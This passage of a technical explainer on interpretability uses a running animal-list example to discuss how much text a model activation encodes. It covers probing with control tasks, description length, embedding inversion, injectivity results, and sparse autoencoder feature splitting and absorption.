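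In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a model can recover from one vector. They placed a random vector before a text, then adjusted the vector over up to 5,000 steps to make the model predict that text, leaving the model itself unchanged. They counted a text as recovered if the model predicted 99 per cent of its tokens when given the correct preceding tokens each time.

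Llama-3.1-8B recovered 1,568 tokens of book text from one vector of 4,096 numbers, and 792 tokens of random words, which it couldn't guess from context. By Kuratov and colleagues' measure, the vector supplied about 4,900 bits of information for the book text and about 4,500 for the random words. The ordered list of eighty animals from the zoo's catalogue takes only 480 bits, so by this measure the vector has room for the whole list even when a model keeps just the category.

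The test behind the figure of 1,568 tokens allowed some errors. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that these errors tend to fall on the first two tokens. When the model has to generate the text from its own earlier output, one early mistake ruins the rest. A vector with over 99.9 per cent accuracy under the original test may therefore recover little. To avoid this, they added tokens one at a time and required perfect recovery at each step. Llama-3.1-8B then reproduced 1,438 tokens on average without errors.

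A vector's capacity depends on the model that reads it as well as on its size. When Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first layer of Qwen3-8B and briefly retrained it, a vector could hold 119 tokens. With eight layers it could hold 625, and with all 36 it could hold 774. Later layers help decode the text, so a vector near the end of a network might hold detail that the few remaining layers can't turn into words.

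These packed vectors are also very different from anything the model computes when it reads. Kuratov and colleagues found that different random starting points led to very different vectors for the same text, often no more alike than vectors for different texts. A point halfway between two vectors that each reproduced the text generally didn't reproduce it without errors. Packed vectors also interfere with the model's other abilities. Tarasov and colleagues found that placing one before a passage lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at choosing the right continuation from 62 to 41 per cent, even though the model could still read the original passage. On a test that required written answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm.

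The packing experiments show that one vector can make a model reproduce a long text, but not that models store text this way. An ordinary model has little need to pack eighty animals into the vector at the last comma, because later tokens can attend to the animals' own positions. Mu and colleagues had to block this kind of attention to make their models compress the prompt.

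## Detail that is present and detail that can be read: probes and reconstruction

The vector at the last comma in a list of animals has enough capacity to encode every animal in the list. To find out how much of the list it does encode, a researcher can train several probes on the same vectors, each for a different level of detail.

Suppose the researcher writes thousands of lists of eight different names, either all animals from the zoo's catalogue or all tools. A model reads each list, and the researcher saves the layer 30 vector at the last comma, then trains probes on these vectors. One probe distinguishes animal lists from tool lists. Another 64, one for each animal, predict whether that animal was on the list. A final probe, trained only on lists with both an owl and a shark, predicts which came earlier. The researcher then tests all the probes on new lists.

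If all the probes succeed, the vector holds much of the ordered list. If only the order probe fails, the vector may hold an unordered collection. If only the category probe succeeds, the vector may be a summary.

The raw accuracies aren't comparable, though. Only one animal list in eight contains an owl, so a probe that always answers "no owl" is right 87.5 per cent of the time on those lists. A fairer test pairs each list containing an owl with a copy in which an eagle replaces the owl, so that half the lists contain an owl. If the replacement weren't a bird, the owl probe might succeed just by detecting birds.

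A probe that scores well on a category doesn't show that the network represents the category, either. If the vector has a separate direction for each animal, a probe can detect "animal" by learning the sum of those directions, just as a probe could count a hen's speckles by adding them up.

### Control tasks

A probe is itself a small trained model, so it may have learned a task instead of reading the answer from the activation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They trained probes on vectors from ELMo, a language model of 2018, to predict each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. For the control task, they picked a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and labelled each occurrence of the word with it. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. The probe's selectivity is then

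selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is hardly better than the linear one on real tags but much better at memorising, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word a vector belongs to, which helps a probe that memorises.

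A probe can learn random tags only if the vectors identify the words, so its score on them is itself evidence about granularity. To check the category probe, a researcher could divide all the names into two random groups, each with half the animals and half the tools. They could then write lists that each draw on only one group, and train a probe to tell the groups apart. The groups differ only in their members. If this probe does about as well as the category probe did, the vectors identify at least some members, and the category probe may have worked by recognising them.

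Critics have questioned what random tags control for. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to the control task is pure memorisation, because a word like "love" always gets the same random tag, whereas in real text it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but other tests in the same paper gave contrary results. The results conflict because any success on random tags lowers a probe's selectivity, even though part of that success may come from word identities in the vectors.

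### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible, and can use a probe to compress them, but has to pay for describing the probe too:

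codelength = bits for the probe − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label yᵢ for activation xᵢ.

An "online" version avoids describing the probe. The sender transmits a first batch of labels without compression, and both sides train the same probe on it. They use that probe to compress the next batch, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. Suppose there are 1,000 lists, half of them with an owl, so that an uncompressed label costs 1 bit. If 100 examples are enough to train a probe that cuts the cost to 0.1 bits per label, the total is

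100 + 900 × 0.1 = 190 bits.

If the probe is useless until it has seen 500 examples, the total is 550 bits, even if it ends up just as accurate.

On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers predicted 97.5 per cent of the real tags and 91.9 per cent of the random ones. The codelengths differed far more, at 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. Voita and Titov also found that codelength, unlike accuracy, stayed stable when they changed the size of the probe. Applied to the lists, the method could show that a probe needs only a handful of examples to read the category from a vector but thousands to read a particular animal, even if its accuracy is good on both.

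### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the reader into the definition of information. They start from a set V of permitted readers, such as all linear probes. The usable information that X gives about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of −log₂ p(y | x) that any reader in V can achieve, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without seeing X. If V contains every possible reader, the result is Shannon's mutual information.

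Suppose two coordinates of an activation are each +1 or −1 at random, and the list contained an owl exactly when their signs agree. Together they determine whether there was an owl, so they carry 1 bit about it. But by this measure a linear probe can do no better than give every list a probability of 50 per cent, so the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits. A probe that can first multiply the two coordinates gets the whole bit.

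Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. An observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it carries as much information as the plain text. For a reader with realistic computing power, its usable information is close to zero until someone decrypts it. Processing can therefore create usable information, although by the data processing inequality it cannot create information in Shannon's sense. Similarly, a detail that a linear probe can't read at layer 30 may become readable at layer 35 without any new information from the text.

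### Probing in recent work

Researchers still use control tasks, and some have adapted them to new shortcuts. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) keeps the original method of assigning one random tag to each word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) needed a different control. Its probes take states from successive positions in a model's written reasoning and predict which ones will succeed when patched into a run. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone.

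One control in that work gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 main probes scored higher than the versions trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

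A probe could use a similar shortcut on lists of animals. "Axolotl" probably takes several tokens, so the probe might detect it from the position of the last comma. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes" a property. That conclusion is too strong if the random labels don't rule out such a shortcut.

### Recovering text from a single vector

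Probes only find details that a researcher thought to look for. Reconstruction asks for the whole text. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tried it on embedding models, which turn a text into one vector so that a search system can find similar texts. Their method works in rounds:

1. A trained network guesses a text from the vector.
2. The embedding model turns the guess into a vector of its own.
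3. Another trained network gets both vectors, their difference and the guess, and writes a better guess.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

One example is a sentence about the artist Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but put his birth in 1974 in Erlangen. By the fourth round, the guess matched the original sentence exactly.

For texts of 32 tokens, the first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6 per cent of the texts exactly, and keeping several candidates in each round raised this to 92 per cent. The vectors were the same throughout, so someone who had only the network that made the first guess would have concluded that they held only a summary of the text.

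On vectors from an OpenAI embedding model, the method recovered 60.9 per cent of texts of about 32 tokens, but only 8 per cent of texts averaging 81 tokens. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results and confirmed that longer texts are harder to recover. They also recovered some passwords. This is good evidence that the detail comes from the vector, because a network can't easily guess a password from its general knowledge of language.

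When Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate, the method's score for how well the recovered text matched the original fell to 13 per cent of its former value, while search quality fell by only about 2 per cent. The noise hid the wording but hardly affected which texts counted as similar. However, the researchers had trained their networks on vectors without noise, so other networks might recover the text better. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), which tests the same method on commercial models, similarly warns that its results don't show how those models would fare against other attacks.

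### Why different texts give different activations

When reconstruction fails, either the method is too weak or the information is missing. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that for language models it is practically never missing. They prove that, with probability 1, no two different texts give the same vector at the last token of the final layer. The theorem makes these assumptions:

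- The model is a transformer in which each position sees only itself and earlier positions, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length.
- Every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Standard attention and common activation functions such as GELU qualify, but rounding doesn't.
- The initial weights come at random from a continuous distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

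If two lists differ only in having an owl or a wolf in third place, a model with random weights gives them different final vectors with probability 1. The squared distance between the vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that random weights have no chance of landing in it, just as a random point on a page has no chance of falling on a line without width. The distance isn't zero everywhere, because some weights separate the lists, such as those that make an attention head attend almost only to the third animal. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that gradient descent can't move a continuous range of possible weights into the thin set.

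A test of about 5 billion pairs of texts, from sources such as Wikipedia and program code, found no two texts with the same vector. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart, a thousand times the threshold for counting two vectors as identical.

The SIPIT algorithm recovers the text from the vectors at every position of one layer. It tries vocabulary tokens in the first position until the model produces the observed first vector, keeps that token, and repeats this for each later position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens each without error, taking 28 seconds per text on average. It tolerates noise as long as the error in each vector is less than half the distance between the vectors of the two closest candidates.

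This result is little evidence of what the last comma holds, because the algorithm also reads the vectors at the word "shark". Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. Someone who knows that a list consists of eighty animals from the catalogue of 64 can recover it position by position in at most 80 × 64 = 5,120 trials. A blind search for the one list that matches the last vector could take 64⁸⁰ trials, a 145-digit number.

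Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the cause isn't missing information. But if every text has its own vector, then even a vector that seems to represent only "animals" determines the whole list. By that standard, no last-token vector is a summary, so we can't use the theorem to tell summaries from detailed representations.

### Collapse at finite precision

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove a result that seems to contradict the theorem in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. They compare a text with a copy whose last token is repeated once more. If the information about positions fades with distance, the final vectors of the two texts get arbitrarily close as the texts get longer.

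They measured this in Gemma 7B by comparing sequences of ones whose lengths differed by one. At a length of about 50, the difference between the final vectors was near the limit of what the number format could represent. With random digits, the vectors also moved closer together, but more slowly. Adding a comma after every third digit kept them well apart.

A simplified attention head shows how both results can hold. Suppose the head attends evenly to n tokens, and that its value is 0 for one of them and 1 for all the others. The average is

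1 − 1/n.

However large n is, the average for a row with a 0 never equals 1, the average for a row without one, so in exact arithmetic the two averages always differ. But models often run in bf16, a 16-bit number format in which the largest number below 1 is 1 − 1/256. Once n exceeds 512, the average for the row with a 0 rounds to 1, and the two averages become equal.

The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues rules out identical vectors for different texts but guarantees no minimum distance between the vectors. Their experiments include rounding, and storing the weights in 4 or 8 bits produced no collisions. But they sampled ordinary texts, while Barbero and colleagues chose texts that are as similar as possible. A list of eighty different animals with commas is closer to ordinary text, so a model is more likely to give the same vector to 300 and 301 repetitions of "owl" than to two such lists.

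Barbero and colleagues also put an upper limit on how strongly each token can affect the final vector. The limit depends on the attention weights along all the paths from that token to the end, and earlier tokens have more paths. When they asked Gemini 1.5 for the only zero in a long row of ones, it did better with the zero at the start than at the end. With the zero at the end, it began to answer "one" at a length of about 300. The derivation treats the attention weights as independent of the text, so the limit is only a rough guide to which animals a model would lose first.

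### How much disturbance a detail survives

Since exact equality is too strict a test, one can ask how far an activation can move before a reader loses the input. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, define an activation as representing whatever a given readout recovers from it, regardless of which input produced it. Many activations can then represent the same input. The "representation size" of an input x is the distance from its normal activation to the farthest one from which the readout still recovers x:

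size(x) = max distance(h, f(x)), over all h that still give x,

where f(x) is the normal activation. In practice they allow small errors in the recovered input.

They read out the input by searching for one whose activation is as close as possible to the disturbed activation. They measure the distance between two activations as 1 minus their correlation. At a distance of 0.7, the disturbed activation has a correlation of only 0.3 with the original, so the noise has about ten times the variance of the original activation. Even so, they recovered images accurately from the lower layers of VGG19, an image classifier, and texts almost perfectly from the lower layers of two language models, BERT and OPT-350m. GPT-2 did worse, though still well above chance.

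Recovery can work despite so much noise because activations have many more dimensions than representing the inputs requires. Random noise mostly points in directions that no real input would produce, so the nearest real activation is still the one the original input produced. The same redundancy kept members and lures seven standard deviations apart in the average of eighty animals.

Onoo and colleagues take this as a challenge to the assumption that networks discard details as they form abstractions. They have a good case for lower and middle layers, but their results are weaker in the higher layers, where abstraction should be most advanced. They suggest that deeper layers may give up some redundancy for compactness. Their results also describe whole layers, so they don't show how much detail a single position would keep.

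Their threshold for text is also lenient. A text counts as recovered if fewer than 30 per cent of its tokens are wrong. A list of eighty one-token animals and eighty commas has 160 tokens, so a reader given only the description "eighty animals, with commas" would pass if it got 33 of the animals right.

For images of random pixels, the representation size was zero in every layer. This may be due more to the search than to the network, since Onoo and colleagues generally used a method that suppresses fine-grained noise in the reconstructed image.

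### What to state about the reader

Whether a reader can recover a detail depends on the reader as well as the activation, so recoverability alone can't distinguish summaries from detailed representations. A reader with exact arithmetic and unlimited time could recover the list from nearly any activation, while a reader using only a single fixed direction may recover just the category.

A useful claim about what can be read from a vector therefore has to state how much training data the reader needs, how much noise it tolerates and how powerful it is. For example, a researcher might report that a linear probe trained on 200 lists can read the category from the last comma at layer 30, even after noise has reduced the correlation with the original vector to 0.3. The same kind of probe might need 20,000 lists to detect an owl, and fail after much weaker noise. Such a vector would be a summary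 for readers with little training data or noisy inputs, and a detailed representation for readers with plenty of training data and clean inputs. Someone worried about privacy should assume a reader with plenty of training data, whereas someone predicting the model's next word needs a reader that resembles the rest of the model.

### Is a linear probe the right reader?

Many researchers would choose a linear probe for that role, arguing that later layers read the residual stream linearly. Each attention head and MLP begins by multiplying its input by a matrix. On this view, if no linear probe can find the owl, the next layer can't either.

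But this describes only the start of what a layer does. In the equations that Barbero and colleagues give for a standard transformer, the layer first rescales its input, which is not a linear step. Attention weights depend on products of vectors from different positions, and an MLP applies a nonlinear function after its first matrix. Take the two coordinates x and y whose signs agree when the list contains an owl, and ignore the rescaling. Two MLP neurons could compute

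max(0, x + y) and max(0, −x − y).

Their sum is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. A single layer can therefore detect an owl even when a linear probe gets 0 bits of usable information about it.

A linear probe can also detect information that the model barely uses. Training on thousands of labelled examples finds the best direction in the whole stream for detecting an owl, but the model's later weights may hardly respond to that direction. Linear probes can also memorise, as shown by their score of 71.2 per cent on random tags.

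The linear standard fits best at the end of the network, where only a rescaling and one fixed matrix remain before the prediction. Earlier activations still have many layers ahead of them, and the packing experiments found that more layers could decode more text from a vector of the same size. At layer 30 of a fifty-layer model, a better choice for V would be decoders about as powerful as the remaining twenty layers. This would still only measure the information available to those layers, so researchers have to change the activation to find out which information the model uses.

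## Broad and narrow features in sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of directions without labels. Researchers often call each entry a latent, to distinguish it from a feature that the model itself represents.

Suppose a list of animals includes owls, and at its last comma a latent for animals is active but no latent for owls is. The vector there may still represent owls, rather than only summarising the list. The dictionary may have no latent for owls, or it may have one that stays inactive when many other animals are present. Both possibilities depend on how researchers trained the autoencoder, especially on the size of the dictionary and how heavily training penalises using many latents at once.

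### The training objective

For an activation h, the autoencoder first computes a strength for each latent,

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · (h − b) + cᵢ),

where the vector eᵢ and the number cᵢ determine when the latent is active. It then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …. Training looks for the values that minimise, on average over many activations,

|h − ĥ|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

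The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Each direction dᵢ has length 1, since training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths. Some autoencoders have no penalty and instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents.

The animal vectors from the averaging example show how this affects granularity. Each had length 1, and half of its squared length came from the category. The table gives three ways to rewrite the vector for "owl", ignoring a small reduction in strength that the penalty causes.

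| Latents used | Total strength | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| "Animal" and the owl's individual part | 1.41 | 0 |
| One latent for the whole owl vector | 1 | 0 |

A small dictionary has too few latents to represent every animal separately, so a single latent for "animal" is often the best option available. A large dictionary can give each animal its own latent. This is as accurate as combining an "animal" latent with one for what distinguishes the particular animal, but it needs less total strength, just as the long side of a right-angled triangle is shorter than the other two sides together. Once every animal has its own latent, the objective no longer favors keeping a separate one for "animal".

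When one vector contains many animals, the penalty can instead favor a broad latent over narrow ones. Suppose the dictionary has a latent for "animal" and one for each individual animal, and λ is 0.05. For a single owl, the owl latent alone gives the lowest loss. For the average of eighty animals, the "animal" latent alone gives the lowest loss, because each animal's individual part has a length of only 0.009, and reproducing it would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error. Yet in the earlier example, a simple decoder could identify the members of that average almost perfectly. An autoencoder that keeps exactly 40 latents can't have eighty animal latents active at once.

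Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, give a formula for when one shared latent becomes cheaper, for a penalty that charges λ per active latent whatever its strength. Suppose k related items are present, and each differs from what they share by a part of length α. A single shared latent costs λ and leaves an error of kα², while separate latents cost kλ and leave none. The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

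λ > α² × k / (k − 1).

The threshold is 2α² for two items and about 1.01α² for eighty, so a longer list favours the category at a lower penalty. On synthetic data, the formula predicted the changeover to within 15 per cent in all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tried. For real activations, k and α are unknown, so the formula is better for explaining the effect than for predicting it.

### Feature splitting

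Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same small model. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

Of the three latents in the middle dictionary, one responds mainly to letters in base64 and another to digits. The third, which at first seemed to follow no rule, responds to base64 strings that decode into readable text. Researchers would have been unlikely to train a probe for that distinction.

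The narrower latents can also differ in how they affect the model's predictions. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. The largest of the three has a latent for "the" in texts about machine learning, which favours "dataset" and "classifier". Latents from a smaller dictionary can merge as well as split in a larger one, so they don't form a neat tree.

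Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, which a large enough dictionary would find and a small dictionary summarises. If so, splitting should stop once the dictionary reaches some size. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues that in theory splitting continues until each direction in which the data lie has its own latent. This again follows from the triangle inequality, because whenever an activation needs two latents, a single latent pointing straight at it would incur a smaller sparsity penalty. A huge dictionary could therefore have a latent for the whole list "shark, horse, owl", but this would not be evidence that the model treats the list as a unit.

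In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the conjecture on two real models by moving latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measuring the effect on the reconstructions. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half that size. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents generally improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so they carried information it had lacked. Other latents overlapped with ones already in the smaller dictionary and made the reconstructions worse unless they replaced those latents.

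Larger dictionaries also combine features that smaller ones keep separate. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and activate two for each coloured shape. A larger one can use nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", and lower the sparsity penalty by activating only one at a time. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four other directions. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts including ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. These sums captured only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions.

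The small dictionaries therefore miss features, and the large ones contain latents that aren't basic. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of the model's basic units, though they leave open whether some other method could.

### Absorption

A split category is still fairly easy to find, because its narrow latents together cover it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a more misleading case. One latent in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, seemed to detect tokens starting with S. It was active on most of these tokens but not on "short", even though the model could spell the word. A latent for variants of "short" was active instead.

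The "short" latent carried the information about the first letter in place of the main latent. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction a probe had learned for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the reconstruction. Switching it off strongly affected the model's answer about the first letter, but had no significant effect after the researchers removed the S component from the latent.

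Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and the sparsity penalty rewards it. Suppose "animal" and "owl" are features with directions a and o, of length 1 and at right angles. An owl activates both, which gives a + o, and other animals activate only "animal". The owl latent can absorb the category if its direction points along a + o. The "animal" latent then detects a − o, so its reading is 1 for other animals but

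(a − o) · (a + o) = 1 − 1 = 0

for an owl. If 20 per cent of inputs contain some other animal and 5 per cent contain an owl, the total strengths are as follows.

| Input | Share of inputs | Separate latents | Owl latent absorbs "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No animal | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Another animal | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| An owl | 5% | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so training prefers the one with the lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues analyse a version in which the absorbing latent's direction can grow longer than 1. With δ for the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, the average strength is then

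0.05 × (2 − δ) + 0.20,

which falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The penalty is lowest when absorption is complete.

Absorption can also be partial. In one toy experiment where the broad feature varied in strength, the broad latent usually dropped to about a fifth of its normal strength when the narrow feature was also present. It switched off completely if the broad feature was also somewhat weaker than usual. A researcher who only checks whether a latent is active would miss much of this partial absorption.

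Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of this work, gives the highest average rates as about 0.35. Changing the sparsity doesn't solve the problem. In dictionaries with more active latents, first-letter latents tended to miss fewer cases but were more often active by mistake, and no dictionary did as well as a linear probe.

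The rates depend on the standard of correctness, which here is a direction that a probe learned from labelled examples. They are evidence that a latent doesn't match a concept the researchers chose, and the model may not represent that concept as one unit either. However, Chanin and colleagues think their measure misses cases, because it counts only those in which the broad latent is completely inactive and a single other latent dominates.

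### What a gap or a missing latent is evidence of

Dorrell explains splitting and absorption with one condition. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another is active. Such a dictionary can't contain both a "labrador" latent and a complete "dog" latent, since every labrador is a dog. It can have latents only for individual breeds (splitting), or a "labrador" latent and another for all other dogs (absorption). Either way, the lack of a complete "dog" latent shows nothing about whether the model represents dogs in general.

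The condition holds well on the autoencoder's training text. Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of latents in a dictionary for GPT-2 and found no violations. The same dictionary violated the condition on French and German Wikipedia and on program code. For example, one latent responded to French loan words in English text but was widely active on French Wikipedia. This matters for experiments with lists, because ordinary training text contains few lists of eighty animals. A latent that looks broad on such lists may be narrow on ordinary text.

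To check whether a narrow latent is missing because of the dictionary, Leask and colleagues compared reconstruction errors on inputs with and without the phrase "make sure", using the latent for that phrase to identify which inputs contained it.

| Dictionary | Error without the phrase | Error with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents, one of them for "make sure" | 2.23 | 2.52 |
| 768 latents, none for "make sure" | 2.70 | 3.29 |

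The phrase raised the error twice as much in the smaller dictionary, which lacked the latent. This suggests that the activations held information about the phrase that the smaller dictionary left out. A researcher could check for the same problem with lists by subtracting the reconstruction from each activation and training a probe on the remainder. If the probe can still tell lists with an owl from lists with an eagle, the missing owl latent is a fault of the dictionary.

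### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* so that a dictionary can keep broad and narrow latents together. Their largest dictionaries have 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 must reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes, and the objective sums the errors. Suppose "animal" is among the first 2,048 latents and "owl" isn't. If the owl latent absorbed the category, so that "animal" stopped firing on owls, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct owls badly. The objective therefore encourages "animal" to stay active on them.

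In a model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", which had a latent of its own. A nested dictionary of 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and an intact latent for female words.

On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 latents active on average, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary dictionary of similar design. It needed one latent per first letter instead of three. However, its reconstruction was slightly worse, capturing 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72, and it took about 50 per cent longer to train.

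Researchers choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries, and these sizes affect which concepts count as broad. The nested objective also favours broad latents, just as the ordinary sparse autoencoder objective favours narrow ones. Nested dictionaries are therefore better for detecting a category without gaps, but finding an "animal" latent in one doesn't show that the model uses that category.

Researchers had often counted one latent as the parent, or broader version, of another if it was active whenever the other was. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test wrongly pairs some unrelated latents. A latent for words such as "today" and "morning" counted as the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was also weakly active on those words. Another latent had no clear meaning but was active on 20 per cent of all tokens, so it counted as the parent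 of many unrelated latents.

Cao and colleagues also require both latents' directions to align with the direction of the narrower concept, which they find by training a probe. This rules out "Today" as a parent of "Republican". Their own autoencoder arranges its latents in a tree during training and allows a latent to be active only if its parent is. They report that it finds far more coherent families than earlier designs, with similar results on absorption and reconstruction.

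*C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to a penalty that treats each activation separately, so that nothing encourages the autoencoder to represent a concept consistently across inputs. It adds a penalty for inconsistency and reports less splitting and absorption without worse reconstructions.

### Testing a single latent

Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, which can make it seem more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues examined the full range of activations for a latent that responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of their training tokens. Overall, 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the latent were in Arabic script, but the share rose from 25 per cent for the weakest activations to 98 per cent for strong ones.

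The latent also missed some Arabic tokens. In a sample of texts, it was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and each time another latent specific to Arabic script was active. Such misses don't appear in a list of the latent's strongest examples, so a researcher has to start from texts that contain the concept and check whether the latent is active.

The lure test from psychology also applies here. A researcher can write pairs of lists that differ in one entry, replacing "owl" with "eagle", "wolf" or "hammer", and compare how strongly the latent activates at the last comma. The made-up rates below illustrate some possible patterns.

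| Active on lists with an owl | Active on other animal lists | Active on tool lists | Likely content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1% | The category |
| 95% | 3% | 1% | The owl |
| 95% | 40% | 1% | Something in between, such as birds |
| 2% | 95% | 1% | The category, with a gap at owls |

The first and last rows would look the same if the researcher tested only lists without owls. In the third row, the latent's activation rate for each animal would help show which animals it groups together. Comparing activation strengths as well as rates would reveal partial absorption.

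Even the owl latent in the second row is poor evidence of an owl when owls are rare. If one list in a hundred contains an owl, the latent is active on an owl list in 0.95 per cent of all lists and on a list without an owl in 2.97 per cent. Only about one in four of the lists that activate it would therefore contain an owl.

### Automatic labels

A dictionary may have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers often use another language model to label each one from texts that activate it. These labels can be too broad or too narrow.

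A label is too broad if it captures the topic of the examples but misses a finer rule. The three base64 latents could easily all have been labelled "base64 text", since even the researchers couldn't at first tell how the third differed. "Starts with S" is also too broad for a latent that doesn't activate on "short". Labels are too narrow when the strongest examples are untypical. If a latent responds to all birds but most strongly to owls, the top twenty texts may all be about owls, leaving the labelling model with no examples of other birds.

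Bussmann and colleagues score a label by asking a language model to use it to predict which inputs will activate the latent. How well this detects an overly broad label depends on which non-activating inputs are included. If they are random texts, the label "animals" would score very well for a latent that activates on owls, because random texts rarely mention animals. The score would drop only if the non-activating inputs included texts about other animals.

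In one test, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of the parts into which they had decomposed a latent, and asked it to pick the matching latent out of five. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. But the four wrong options were latents picked at random, so the labels "scientist, famous person, German" would usually be enough to identify the Einstein latent. The same labels might not have helped much if the other options had included Max Planck and Werner Heisenberg.

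### Directions for categories and members

Splitting may remove the latent for a category, but the category can still show up in the angles between the narrow latents. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a latent for commas also implies "punctuation mark", so its direction contains that of the broader concept. Suppose the directions for three concepts, before scaling to length 1, are

animal = (3, 0, 0), owl = (3, 2, 1), eagle = (3, 2, −1).

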